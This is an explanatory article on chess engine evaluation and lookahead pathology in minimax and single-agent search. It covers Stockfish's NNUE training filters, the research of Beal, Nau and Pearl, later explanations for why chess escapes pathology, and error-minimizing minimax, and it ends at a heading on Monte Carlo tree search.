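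Stockfish's first NNUE networks learned to predict the score that its old evaluator would give after a search of moderate depth. *Chess AI* calls NNUE a search depth multiplier because a single evaluation approximates what the old program needed several plies of search to find.

This works badly for positions in the middle of an exchange, where the correct score depends on an exact sequence of captures and moving one piece by one square can change it by the value of a queen. In the 2022 discussion *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?*, started by the programmer nkg114mc, the Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk described three ways to deal with such positions.

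The original trainer ran a quiescence search from each position and trained the network on the quiet position at the end of it. Its successor skipped any position in which the king was in check or the best move was a capture, which removed 20 to 40 per cent of the data. When the team trained on every position instead, the networks were about 100 Elo worse, a figure Sobczyk gave from memory. nkg114mc had seen a loss of 60 to 80 points in a different engine with a simple linear evaluator, so the problem does not seem specific to Stockfish or to neural networks.

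Others distinguish quiet from noisy positions differently. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) treats a position as noisy if its plain evaluation differs sharply from the result of a quiescence search, and reports that noisy positions drastically damage training. Stockfish's filters also became stricter. In *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614*, Xu (2022) ran a six-ply search on about half of an existing dataset and removed positions in which either of the two best moves was a capture. Two months later, in *Dev Builds » 20230209-0650*, Xu (2023) also removed positions that probably had only one good move. Both networks passed Stockfish's tests and became the default, with gains of about 4 to 5 points in local tests. Each update also added new data, so the gains can't be credited to the filters alone.

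With these filters, the network learns to evaluate quiet positions, while quiescence search resolves captures and the main search handles checks. Removing positions with only one good move follows the same division, because the search is likely to apply a singular extension there. The documentation of *sable chess net*, a small hobby engine, justifies the filtering on the grounds that when the best move is a capture, the tactic rather than the static evaluation decides the game.

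This arrangement makes the network most reliable at the quiet ends of lines, where positions resemble its training data. If a program also uses the network for pruning decisions in the middle of an exchange, it is applying it to a kind of position that training left out. The arrangement also affects quiet threats, which quiescence search can't find. In Berliner's position, the black move that traps the bishop is a pawn advance, so a filter that removes only captures and checks would keep the position, and the position's training score would include the loss of the bishop. A network could then learn to recognise the trap. The 2023 filter, however, might well remove the position, because Black has only one move that wins the piece.

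### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent versions of Stockfish give the evaluation network more information about threats. sscg13 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, describes new inputs for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. Previously, the network had to work out attacks from the positions of the pieces. In long test games, the new version won 7,417, lost 7,110 and drew the rest. The inputs could plausibly help with forks, which capture-only searches have always handled badly, but the tests measured only overall strength.

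The change appeared in Stockfish 18, together with a refined use of *correction history*, which the developers say adjusts evaluations during a game using patterns the search has found. If searches keep returning lower scores than the network gave to similar positions, the program lowers its later evaluations of such positions. The developers say that this and other refinements helped the engine with stalemates and with fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side can't be dislodged however long the game continues. Searching deeper is of little use alone in a fortress, since there is no breakthrough to find.

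Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, dropped its second, smaller network, which had handled easy positions, because that network performed poorly in some of them. Its developers trained the remaining network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela Chess Zero network had scored. The release notes do not include a filtering rule, so the practice described above, from 2022 and 2023, may have changed.

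A better evaluator can still make a program weaker if it is too slow. tony (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, describes a network that judged positions better but took longer to compute. It failed the test with short thinking times, winning 97,403 games and losing 98,082. When the testers limited thinking by positions searched instead of seconds, it won 6,130 and lost 5,891. It also won 18,989 and lost 18,641 with very long thinking times, and the developers adopted it for that reason, although they did not know why it gained from longer thinking times.

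### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, runs a large network on a graphics processor and has no separate quiescence search. The network therefore has to evaluate positions in the middle of an exchange and learn from its training games that a queen under attack is about to be captured.

If the network gets such a position wrong, the tree search has to correct it. Suppose the network gives +0.6 to the position after White's queen takes the defended pawn, and −0.9 to the position after Black recaptures. If every later visit follows the recapture, the average value of the capture is −0.15 after two visits, −0.53 after four and −0.75 after ten. Minimax would replace the +0.6 with −0.9 as soon as it found the recapture. How soon the average recovers also depends on the policy prior for the recapture.

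In *Missing Mates* (2018), a discussion among Leela's users, Joseph Ellis complained that an early version of the engine was missing forced checkmates in three to six moves, mistakes far below its usual standard. Another participant answered that the network was still new and often failed to recognize positions with mating patterns. He thought the remedy was to add random variation to the training games, so that they would include more of these positions. An alpha-beta program with a poor evaluator would have found the shorter mates by searching every move.

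Leela has since become one of the strongest engines in the world. Figures from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal* show that it lost six finals in a row to Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship, most recently in 2025 with 21 wins, 36 losses and 43 draws. In 2026 Reckless took Leela's place in the final and also lost to Stockfish. Leela's losses are a poor test of the two designs because the engines run on different hardware and Stockfish's network learned much of its evaluation from Leela's data, which the Stockfish 17 release notes describe as "essential" for training.

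## How deeper minimax search can make decisions worse

Quiescence search and search extensions are based on the assumption that looking further improves a program's decisions and that the only drawback is the extra time. Around 1980, two researchers working separately found games in which this is false. In one of these games, a program that searches ten plies picks the right move less often than a program that searches one ply with the same evaluator. This effect is called lookahead pathology, and it occurs only when a search stops before the end of the game.

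The horizon effect is a mistake in a particular position, while lookahead pathology is a decline in average decision quality over many positions as search depth grows. Random errors in the evaluator are enough to cause the pathology, even without delaying moves. Chess has horizon effects, but chess programs play better on average when they search deeper. The board-splitting game described below always lasts the same number of moves, so neither player can delay the result, yet deeper search still makes decisions worse.

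### Two independent discoveries

Dana Nau found the problem as a doctoral student at Duke University. His *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* (1979) credits B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University with suggesting a study of when searching *n* + 1 levels is better than searching *n*. Programmers almost unanimously believed that deeper search was always better, citing as evidence that their programs won more games with it. Nau knew of no earlier theoretical work on the question.

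Donald Beal, a University of London lecturer and chess programmer, published his own analysis in 1980. An edited version appears in his doctoral thesis, *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999). He found that backing up a value from deeper in the tree makes it slightly less reliable, though he had set out to calculate how much more reliable it would become. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) credits both Beal and Nau with discovering the pathology. As the Chess Programming Wiki's *Pathology* points out, Beal measured how often a position's value is wrong, while Nau measured how often the program picks the wrong move.

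### How errors grow

Beal's result is easiest to follow in a game without draws where every position offers two moves. With best play on both sides, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and a loss if both moves lead to positions the opponent wins.

Suppose the player to move wins a fraction *a* of the positions at every ply, and the values of neighbouring positions are independent. A position is lost when both moves lead to wins for the opponent, which happens with probability *a*². So 1 − *a* = *a*², which gives *a* ≈ 0.618.

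The evaluator labels each leaf a win or a loss and sometimes gets it wrong, independently from leaf to leaf. Let *x* be the chance that it calls a win a loss, and *y* the chance that it calls a loss a win. Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, gives equations for how these two errors change with each ply of backup. With two moves per position they become

$$y' = 1-(1-x)^2$$

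$$x' = 0.764\,y(1-x) + 0.236\,y^2$$

The first equation covers lost positions, where both moves lead to wins for the opponent. The search detects the loss only if it labels both moves correctly, which has probability (1 − *x*)². If it mislabels either one, the player seems to have an escape.

The second equation is about won positions. In 76.4 per cent of them, only one of the two moves wins. The search misses the win if it mislabels the position after the winning move (probability *y*) and correctly labels the position after the other move (probability 1 − *x*). If it gets both wrong, the errors cancel and it still labels the original position a win. In the remaining 23.6 per cent, both moves win, and the search misses the win only if it mislabels both resulting positions (probability *y*²).

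The table starts with an evaluator that misjudges 10 per cent of won positions and 10 per cent of lost positions. The total error rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by how common won and lost positions are.

| Plies of backup | Wins called losses (*x*) | Losses called wins (*y*) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
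| 3 | 9.4% | 26.6% | 16.0% |

The first ply of backup reduces the error in won positions from 10 to 7.1 per cent, but it does more harm in lost positions, where the error nearly doubles. Zuckerman and colleagues show the same effect by grouping positions by how many of their two moves win. With a 10 per cent error at the leaves, the error after one ply is 1 per cent if both moves win, 9 per cent if one does and 19 per cent if neither does. Only the last group gets worse, but it is large enough to outweigh the improvement in the others. At the next ply the harm extends to won positions, because identifying a winning move requires recognising that it leaves the opponent in a lost position.

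Beal questioned whether the error in a position's value was the right measure, since a program has to choose a move and may not need an accurate value to do so. In this model, deeper search also makes the choice of move worse. Suppose one move wins and the other loses. If the search mislabels exactly one of the resulting positions, the two moves look equal and the program has to guess. If it mislabels both, the program picks the losing move. The chance of a wrong choice is half of *x* + *y*, which is 10 per cent for a one-ply search, 13.1 per cent for two plies, 14.0 for three and 18.0 for four. Luštrek notes that the error tends towards 50 per cent as depth increases, which is the error rate of choosing at random.

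### More moves, faster growth

Beal worked out the growth for any number of moves *b*, assuming that errors are rare. If *k* is the fraction of positions that the player to move loses, one ply of backup multiplies the error rate by about

$$\frac{bk}{1-k}$$

A lost position has *b* moves, and it looks won if the position after any of them is mislabeled, which contributes *bk*. A won position with exactly one winning move looks lost if the position after that move is mislabeled, which contributes *bk*²/(1 − *k*). These two contributions add up to the formula. Positions with several winning moves contribute almost nothing, because several rare errors would have to occur at once.

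The error grows by a factor of 1.24 per ply with two moves per position, 1.97 with 10, and 2.82 with 40. For a typical chess position, with 35 moves, Nau's figures for *k* imply a factor of about 2.7. At that rate, an evaluator that was wrong about one position in 10,000 would be wrong about one in 180 after four plies of search.

Chess programs don't behave like this. Beal called the result disappointing and concluded that his model had left out some essential property of real game trees. He listed several possible causes, including the restriction to two values and the assumption that errors are independent of the positions' true values.

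### When every move looks the same

Nau's model removed one of these restrictions by allowing the evaluator to return any whole number from 0 to some maximum. In his trees, every position where the choice matters has *m* correct moves and *n* incorrect ones. The evaluator tends to score wins and losses differently, but its errors are random and independent across positions.

Nau's 1980 summary, *Pathology on Game Trees*, states the main theorem. For almost every evaluator of this kind, and for all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*, the chance of a correct decision tends to *m*/(*m* + *n*) as the search gets deeper, which is the chance of picking a correct move at random. Nau also calculated the decline for five evaluators on the tree with one correct and one incorrect move, and in every case the chance approached 50 per cent. One of the evaluators he used in the thesis gave won positions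 the highest possible score 80 per cent of the time.

Deeper minimax search can make decisions worse because all the moves in a position become increasingly likely to tie with the same minimax value, and the program then has to pick one at random. The leaves may still contain useful information about which move is better, but repeatedly taking maxima and minima removes it.

### Pearl's board-splitting game

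These trees were mathematical constructions, which left open whether any game with actual rules and a sensible evaluator behaved the same way. Nau (1982) answered this question in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search algorithms.

The game starts with a board of squares, each containing a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board into left and right halves and throws one away. The second player cuts what remains into top and bottom halves and throws one away. They continue in turn until one square is left. The player who moved last, whom Nau calls Max, wins if that square contains a 1, and the opponent, Min, wins if it contains a 0.

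Each square contains a 1 with probability 0.382. On large boards, Max would win almost every game if this probability were higher, and Min would if it were lower. At 0.382, the player to move has a winning strategy 61.8 per cent of the time, whether the number of moves left is odd or even. This is the same fraction as in the error calculation above.

Nau's evaluator counts the ones. This is a sensible choice, since a board with more ones is more likely to be a win for Max, but it can be wrong. Here are two boards with two moves left and Min to play:

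```
1 0        1 0
0 1        1 0
```

Both contain two 1s. On the left, each column has a 1, so Max wins whichever column Min keeps. On the right, Min keeps the second column and wins.

Nau calculated the exact probability that a minimax search picks the winning move in positions where one move wins and the other loses, with ties broken at random. The table gives some of his results.

| Search depth | Chance of a correct decision, 7 moves left | Chance of a correct decision, 15 moves left |
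|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.773 | 0.574 |
| 5 | 0.806 | 0.563 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.559 |
| 10 | | 0.538 |
| 12 | | 0.555 |
| 13 | | 0.501 |
| 14 | | 1 |

Deeper search helps when seven moves are left, but with 15 left, each extra ply up to the tenth lowers the chance of a correct decision. Accuracy recovers slightly at depths 11 and 12, then falls to barely better than chance at depth 13. At depth 14 the program always decides correctly, because the leaves have only one move left. Max wins such a board if and only if it contains at least one 1, so counting the 1s always identifies the winner.

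Nau checked the calculation by simulating 3,200 random games for each length from 3 to 14 moves. The results agreed with the exact figures to within about 4 per cent in every case. With 14 moves left, the simulated chance of a correct decision fell from 0.622 at depth 1 to 0.500 at depth 12. Nau expected the decline to continue for games longer than 15 moves but could not prove it. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the length of the game, and his attempt at 16 moves ended when the computer crashed after about 48 hours.

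### Why better estimates near the end don't help

Some readers of Nau's earlier work thought chess might avoid pathology because evaluators become more accurate towards the end of a game, so a deeper search relies on better estimates. But experts on chess programs told Nau that the evaluators of the time were notoriously bad at endgames. Pearl's game directly tests the idea because its evaluator does become more accurate towards the end. Counting ones identifies the better of two boards 58.8 per cent of the time when each has 14 moves left, and 94.7 per cent when each has two.

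With 15 moves to go, a one-ply search compares two boards of the first kind. A 13-ply search evaluates boards of the second kind but must back those estimates up through 12 plies, and it chooses correctly only 50.1 per cent of the time.

A short calculation shows how deeper search loses information. A board with two moves left has four squares, so its count of ones is between 0 and 4. The chance that the count is at least 2 is 0.493. At a ply where Max chooses, the backed-up value is at least 2 if either option reaches 2, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.493)² = 0.743. At the next ply up, Min chooses, so both options must reach 2, which has probability 0.743² = 0.553. Each such pair of plies raises the probability further, and after six pairs it is 0.999. The chance of a value of at least 3 starts at 0.159 and falls to 0.086 after one pair and practically zero after six. Almost every position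 therefore ends up with a value of exactly 2, and the program usually picks at random between two moves worth 2 each, as one would expect from Nau's theorem about ties.

So a deeper search gains from better estimates and loses from extra backup. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) cites Pearl's result that, for one class of games and a wide range of evaluators, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each extra ply to avoid pathology. In the board-splitting game, the chance that a direct count picks the wrong move falls only from 41.2 to 39.9 per cent between 15 and 14 moves left. Between four and three moves left, it falls from 9.8 to 5.3 per cent, a drop of nearly half. Pearl's measure of error may differ from this one, but the comparison suggests why depth helps in short games and hurts in long ones.

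The number of moves per position also matters, as Beal's formula implies. Nau's 1983 paper includes simulations of the game with boards cut into more than two pieces. With seven moves left, searching to depth 5 instead of depth 1 raised the share of correct decisions from 0.762 to 0.811 when there were two pieces to choose from, but lowered it from 0.666 to 0.624 with three pieces and from 0.594 to 0.538 with five. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions on the evaluator, ties become almost certain as depth increases if the number of moves per position is large enough.

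### Treating estimates as facts

Minimax was designed for exact values. If both of a player's moves lead to certain wins for the opponent, the player has certainly lost. But the same rule loses relevant information when it is applied to estimates. Suppose each move gives the opponent a 90 per cent chance of a won position. Minimax takes the better of the player's two 10 per cent chances, so it rates the player's chance at 10 per cent. But if the two estimates are independent, the chance that at least one move wins is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent.

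Pearl proposed backing up probabilities in this second way, and Nau tested a version of it that rescaled an ordinary evaluator's scores to lie between 0 and 1. In the board-splitting game, the new rule removed the pathology and made correct decisions significantly more often than minimax. This is good evidence that much of the damage comes from the backup rule. But when Nau played the two methods against each other in 3,200 games, the probability rule won only slightly more often. Nguyen and Ramanujan later found pathology in Monte Carlo tree search too, so replacing minimax's backup rule does not always prevent it.

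The probability rule and the calculations that predict pathology also assume that the strengths of neighbouring positions are independent. This is true in Pearl's game, because each half of the board is filled separately and a strong position is as likely as a weak one to have a weak neighbour. Nau suspected that this was the main difference from chess, where one move usually changes a position only a little. When he kept the rules and the evaluator the same but filled the boards so that neighbouring positions had similar strength, the pathology disappeared at every length he tested.

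## Why most real games escape lookahead pathology, and where it remains

Ken Thompson measured how much search depth improves play in chess by running versions of his program Belle against each other. The versions shared one evaluator and searched between three and eight plies before starting a quiescence search. According to *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* (Kaindl, 1988), their ratings rose from 1091 to 2320 Elo, about 250 points per ply, and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version 16½ to 3½. In Beal's model, errors in a tree with as many moves per position as chess would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each ply. Chess must therefore have some property that the model lacks, and researchers have proposed several candidates.

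### Similar neighbours

Nau compared Pearl's board-splitting game with incremental games, which have the same rules but fill the board differently. Nau gave each branch of the game tree a value of +1 or −1 by coin toss. The strength of a position is the sum of the values on the path leading to it, and a final square contains a 1 if its strength is positive. Sibling positions share all but the last branch of their paths, so their strengths differ by at most 2. If the strength has reached +6 with four moves left, every remaining square contains a 1, so neither player can change the result.

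The table compares the two games with 14 moves left, using Nau's simulations of 3,200 games each.

| Search depth | Correct decisions, Pearl's game | Correct decisions, incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.922 |
| 8 | 0.575 | 0.959 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.981 |

When neighbouring positions are similar, a lost position tends to be lost by a wide margin, and the opponent usually has several ways to win. Having several winning answers reduces the error of a deeper search. In the earlier example, with two moves per position and a 10 per cent error at the leaves, a one-ply search mislabels 19 per cent of lost positions. A two-ply search still mislabels about 17 per cent if the opponent has only one winning answer to each move, but 2 per cent if both answers win, because the search would have to misjudge both answers to the same move.

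Researchers disagreed about whether chess has enough of this similarity. Beal examined the ending of king and pawn against king, for which he had a complete database of correct results, and concluded that its values cluster enough to make deeper search beneficial. Pearl doubted that this held for chess in general, since a player can spoil almost any strong position with one stupid move. Kaindl replied that a program searching every legal move spends most of its time on positions that follow stupid moves. In most of those, one side is so far ahead that another mistake would not matter. This argument is plausible, but Kaindl admitted that it is hard to prove formally.

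The two games in Nau's comparison differ in evaluator accuracy as well as similarity. At depth 1, counting ones picks the right move 87.7 per cent of the time in the incremental game, against 62.2 per cent in Pearl's game. Kaindl pointed this out and added that searching deeper brings modest gains in the incremental games compared with chess. Similarity may be enough to prevent pathology, but it may not explain why chess programs gain 250 Elo points per ply.

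### Early endings and tactics

Pearl's 1983 explanation was that real games can end abruptly. If a chess program finds a checkmate at the third ply, that position has an exact value, which the program can carry back without error. When Pearl added endings at random throughout his trees, the pathology disappeared.

Kaindl objected that chess searches find too few terminal positions for this to matter much. Statistics from the program Merlin at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship suggest that checkmates and stalemates usually make up less than 0.1 per cent of the positions in a search tree and seldom reach 1 per cent. Deeper search also helps in positions where the program finds no checkmates or stalemates.

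Kaindl thought the benefit of deeper search came mainly from tactics. Suppose a white pawn can advance and attack two black rooks at once. The material count is the same after the advance, but a search a few plies deeper finds that White wins a rook. The deeper search replaces the evaluator's estimate of the tactical outcome with a calculation. Kaindl built a model based on the difference in reliability between evaluations of quiet and unsettled positions, but it was too complicated to analyse, and he called its match with observed behaviour a conjecture. It does fit the large gains that simple engines get from quiescence search.

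### Evaluators with many values

Beal's model has only wins and losses, and its evaluator is as likely to misjudge a large advantage as a narrow one. Real evaluators return a range of numbers and are most likely to misjudge who is winning when the position is close. Anton Scheucher and Kaindl argued for such evaluators in *Benefits of Using Multivalued Functions for Minimaxing* (1998).

In 2005, Mitja Luštrek, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams extended this work with a model that Luštrek describes in *Pathology in heuristic search*. The model is the same as Beal's except that positions have real-number values and the evaluator adds Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve). This change removes the pathology even without any built-in similarity between neighbouring positions.

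Suppose the evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of one pawn. If White's true lead is 0.2 pawns, the evaluation favours the wrong side 42 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent if the lead is 2 pawns. When a game is still undecided, most positions a move or two away are nearly even, while many positions further down the tree are clearly won or lost. A deeper search therefore misjudges who is winning at a smaller share of its leaves, and Luštrek and his co-workers showed that this outweighs the growth of errors during backup.

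Luštrek also argues that taking a maximum reduces noise. If the estimate for the better of two moves is too low, the other move's estimate may be higher and closer to the truth, and the program will use that instead. How much this helps depends on how far apart the moves are in value. When the better move is worth more by one standard deviation of the estimates' error, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the maximum is about a tenth smaller than that of a single estimate. When the two moves are equally good, the typical error doesn't shrink, and the maximum tends to be too high.

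The pathology returns if the evaluator has too few possible values. Each ply of minimax discards extreme values, so a coarse scale soon shrinks to two values and the model behaves like Beal's again. This also happened in Pearl's game, where the backed-up counts of ones nearly all became 2. With more moves per position, each ply discards a larger share of the values and the scale collapses sooner. *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) summarises a 2006 result by Luštrek, Gams and Bratko on how many values an evaluator needs to avoid this. The number grows exponentially with the number of moves per position if neighbouring positions are independent, but stays rather low if they are similar. Most chess evaluators return thousands of different values.

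An evaluator can also be wrong without affecting the choice of move. Aleksander Sadikov, Bratko and Igor Kononenko studied the chess ending of king and rook against king in 2005. Wilson and colleagues report that they found deeper search could make the backed-up values less accurate while making the decisions better. They attributed this to a common bias in the evaluator's errors. If two moves are worth 3 and 1 and the search overrates both by 2, it returns 5 and 3, and the program still plays the better one. This answers part of Beal's worry about his own measure, but only when the bias is about the same across all the leaves. An evaluator that overrates one type of position and not another can still rank the worse move higher.

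### Three factors and three games

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) brought most of these explanations together in an account based on three factors. Pathology is most likely when positions offer many moves (a high branching factor), neighbouring positions have unrelated values (low local similarity) and the evaluator returns few distinct values (low granularity).

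Tavčar's *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search* (2012) examines how these factors interact, using 10,000 artificial trees for each combination of 2 to 10 moves per position, 2 to 300 evaluator values and 11 levels of similarity between neighbouring positions. The trees had a single player who always takes the maximum, so the results describe minimax only by analogy. Tavčar counted a combination as pathological if searching to a deeper level produced wrong decisions more often than searching to a shallower one. Similarity had the largest effect. Most combinations of the other two factors were pathological when neighbours were independent, but almost none were at the greatest similarity, where adding moves also made little difference.

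Similarity is hard to increase directly in a real game, but researchers have varied it indirectly. In *Search Pathology of 8 Puzzle* (2007), Piltaver and colleagues created variants of the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. One variant allowed diagonal moves. Tavčar reports that pathology decreased as similarity increased, both in these variants and in mazes he generated.

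Nau and colleagues also tested for pathology in two chess endgames, the 8-puzzle and kalah, an African board game in which players move stones around a row of pits. In all three games, looking further ahead made decisions worse in some situations, and the results followed the trends in their artificial trees. Pathology is therefore more common than earlier researchers had assumed. The chess experiments covered only two endgames, so they don't overturn the evidence that depth helps chess programs over a whole game. The researchers also modified kalah to make it easier to study.

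Zuckerman and colleagues later gave a reason to expect such pockets in any game that either player can win. Such a game must contain positions that are lost for the player to move, and a single ply of minimax adds error at those positions. Whether that error reaches the root depends on the parts of the tree above and below them.

### One agent and no opponent

Pathology also occurs in problems with no opponent, such as finding the shortest route to a goal. The evaluator, usually called a heuristic, estimates the remaining distance, and the agent heads for the position where the distance covered plus the estimate is smallest. A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining distance. It is *consistent* if its estimates for two positions never differ by more than the distance between those positions.

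Vadim Bulitko and colleagues discovered lookahead pathology in single-agent search in 2003, using a small artificial tree. Bulitko later found it in the 8-puzzle with a heuristic computed by a neural network. Pathology can occur even when the heuristic is admissible and consistent. In an example with such a heuristic in Luštrek (2005), *Pathology in Single Agent Search*, the error rises from 0.461 at depth 1 to 0.486 at depth 2.

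The most detailed evidence comes from computer games, where dozens of characters may need routes within a few milliseconds and a program can't plan each route in full. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, used five maps from a commercial role-playing game and 1,000 problems with the goal 90 to 100 steps away. Their agent worked as follows:

1. It examined every square within *d* moves of its position.
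2. It estimated the distance from each square on the edge of that area to the goal, ignoring obstacles.
3. It walked to the most promising edge square and searched again from there.
4. If a search showed that the goal was further away than it had assumed, the agent raised its stored estimate for the square it had started from. This learning eventually leads it around obstacles that it can't see past.

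The researchers tried every depth from 1 to 10 and called a problem pathological if any of the nine increases in depth made the result worse. By that test, 92.8 per cent of problems were pathological in path length and 93.7 per cent in the share of wrong moves. But when they placed the agent on individual squares and checked its first move, only 3.9 per cent of the squares were pathological. Most of the pathology therefore came from how the agent used its searches.

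| Experiment | Problems where wrong moves increased at least once |
|---|---|
| Normal agent | 93.7% |
| Normal agent, with wrong moves counted as if it had not learned | 70.4% |
| Agent that searches after every move | 34.7% |
| Random squares, no learning | 16.9% |

Learning adds to the pathology because it helps shallow searches more than deep ones. An agent that searches less deeply wanders more and returns to squares whose estimates it has already corrected, so it performs better than its search depth would suggest.

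How often the agent searches matters even more. An agent with depth 10 examines up to 441 squares in one search but then walks ten steps before searching again, so it averages up to 44 squares per step, compared with 9 for an agent with depth 1. Deep search therefore has a much smaller advantage than its depth implies, and small disturbances can reverse that advantage. Searching after every move removed more than half of the pathology and made paths 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above 1, but at depth 10 the agent examined 10.8 times as many squares per move.

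Counting any increase in error as pathology is lenient, since chance alone can produce a small rise somewhere in nine comparisons. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (2006), counted only increases of more than 9 per cent in the share of wrong moves. On a set of problems that included shorter routes, 57.7 per cent were still pathological for the normal agent, compared with 4.3 per cent for random squares. The effect is real, but the figures above 90 per cent exaggerate how serious it is.

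### Optimistic or pessimistic estimates

Researchers disagree about which kind of heuristic prevents single-agent pathology. In experiments on artificial trees, Luštrek found that the most important property was that estimates of total cost never fall along a path. Admissibility, which means that the heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal, also helped. In the 8-puzzle, however, Sadikov and Bratko found that pessimistic heuristics, which overestimate that distance, did better than optimistic ones.

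The pathfinding study gives a reason to prefer pessimistic estimates. An agent picks the square with the lowest total, so when estimates are optimistic, it tends to pick a square whose estimate is far too low. A deeper search considers more squares, so it is more likely to include one of these. On open ground, the edge of the searched area has 8 squares at depth 1 and 80 at depth 10. If one estimate in 50 were far too low and errors were independent, the chance of including at least one would rise from 15 to 80 per cent. With pessimistic estimates, the squares with the lowest totals tend to have small errors, so considering more squares helps.

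Luštrek and Bulitko tested this by reversing the sign of every error, so that an estimate 5 steps too low became 5 steps too high. The share of problems with some pathology in path length fell from 92.8 to 86.2 per cent, but the share in which the path got longer at four or more of the nine increases in depth rose from 18 to 55 per cent. With the errors reversed, the paths were nearly optimal and 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter than with the optimistic heuristic.

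So in this test, pessimism greatly improved the routes but didn't reliably prevent pathology. The heuristic was also artificial, because reversing an error requires knowing the true distance. Consistency was no better a safeguard, since a version of the agent whose updates kept its estimates consistent still had pathology in 93 per cent of problems. Safeguards that work in small artificial trees or in a sliding puzzle evidently don't carry over to maps.

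### Random numbers at the leaves

In chess, deeper search can improve play even when the evaluations are random. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the evaluator with a random number generator. A one-ply search then plays random moves, but they found that playing strength rose rapidly with depth. According to Isenberg in the TalkChess thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*, the random evaluator badly beat a player that chose its moves at random, and the experiment included a precaution against deeper searches winning just because they could find checkmates.

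The explanation is *mobility*, the number of legal moves a player has. Suppose White searches two plies, and every leaf gets a random number between 0 and 1. One white move leaves Black 5 replies and another leaves Black 30. Minimax gives each white move the lowest number among Black's replies. Each of the 35 numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the lowest is in the group of 30 with probability 30/35, or about 86 per cent. When it is, White prefers the move that leaves Black 5 replies. At the third ply White takes a maximum, which is likely to be higher when White has more moves. The search therefore favours positions where White has many options and Black has few, and in chess such positions are usually good for White.

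Levene and Fenner analysed this mechanism mathematically in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*. If a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's replies, a two-ply random search is provably stronger than a one-ply search. Proving the same for greater depths is harder.

The models of Beal and Nau could not show this effect because every position in them had the same number of moves. In Pearl's game, random numbers at the leaves would produce random play at any depth short of the end of the game. The shape of a chess tree, by contrast, contains information about which side is doing well, and minimax extracts some of it regardless of what the evaluator returns. Improvement with depth is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is any good.

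### Error-minimizing minimax

If pathology occurs in parts of most games, a program could try to detect those parts and search them less deeply. Wilson and colleagues designed *error-minimizing minimax* to do this. For each position, the program computes a label, win or loss, and estimates the chance that the label is wrong. It does this once by evaluating the position directly and once by backing up the results of a deeper search, then keeps the label with the smaller estimated error.

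Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the chance of error for the position after move *i*. If every move appears to lose, the position looks lost, and that label is wrong if any of the others is:

$$1-\prod_i (1-e_i)$$

If at least one move appears to win, the position looks won. For that to be wrong, every apparent win must be an error and every apparent loss must be correct:

$$\prod_{\text{wins}} e_i \times \prod_{\text{losses}} (1-e_i)$$

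If the result is above one half, the program switches the label and subtracts the error from 1.

Suppose a program searches two plies, with two moves per position and an evaluator that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. For each position after White's move, it keeps either the search result or a direct evaluation, whichever has the lower error. After White's first move, both of Black's replies look lost for Black. The search result has an error of 19 per cent, but a direct evaluation gives the same label with an error of 10 per cent, so the program keeps the direct evaluation. After White's other move, one of Black's replies appears to win for Black. The search result has an error of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, so the program keeps it. White's original position then looks won, with an error of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1 per cent. Without the direct evaluation, the error would have been 0.19 × 0.91,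 or 17.3 per cent.

The researchers compared error-minimizing minimax with ordinary minimax and with the *product rule*, which backs up probabilities of winning, as Pearl had proposed. They used 10,000 board-splitting games of ten moves, with two or three choices per move. With an artificial evaluator that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, error-minimizing minimax made the most correct decisions as depth increased and was the only one of the three methods without pathology. It also did best with that evaluator in incremental games. When the evaluator instead compared the numbers of ones and zeros, the product rule was slightly ahead in both kinds of game, but error-minimizing minimax still clearly beat ordinary minimax. Zuckerman and colleagues found that error-minimizing minimax improved play in kalah when the degree of pathology was large.

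Wilson and colleagues found no equivalent of alpha-beta pruning for this method, because the program needs the error of every move to compute the error of the position. It therefore has to examine every leaf and can't search as deeply in the same time. In a game where depth helps, the program would lose more from the shallower search than it could expect to gain from the better backup.

It also needs information that programs rarely have. The version the researchers tested accepts only two values, win and loss, and needs to be given the evaluator's error rate. They measured that rate for the board-splitting games by solving many games completely, which nobody can do for chess. The formulas also treat errors as independent, but the researchers acknowledged that an evaluator that misjudges one position will probably misjudge the positions that follow from it. Multiplying the error rates then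 makes the search look more reliable than it is.

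## Traps and pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

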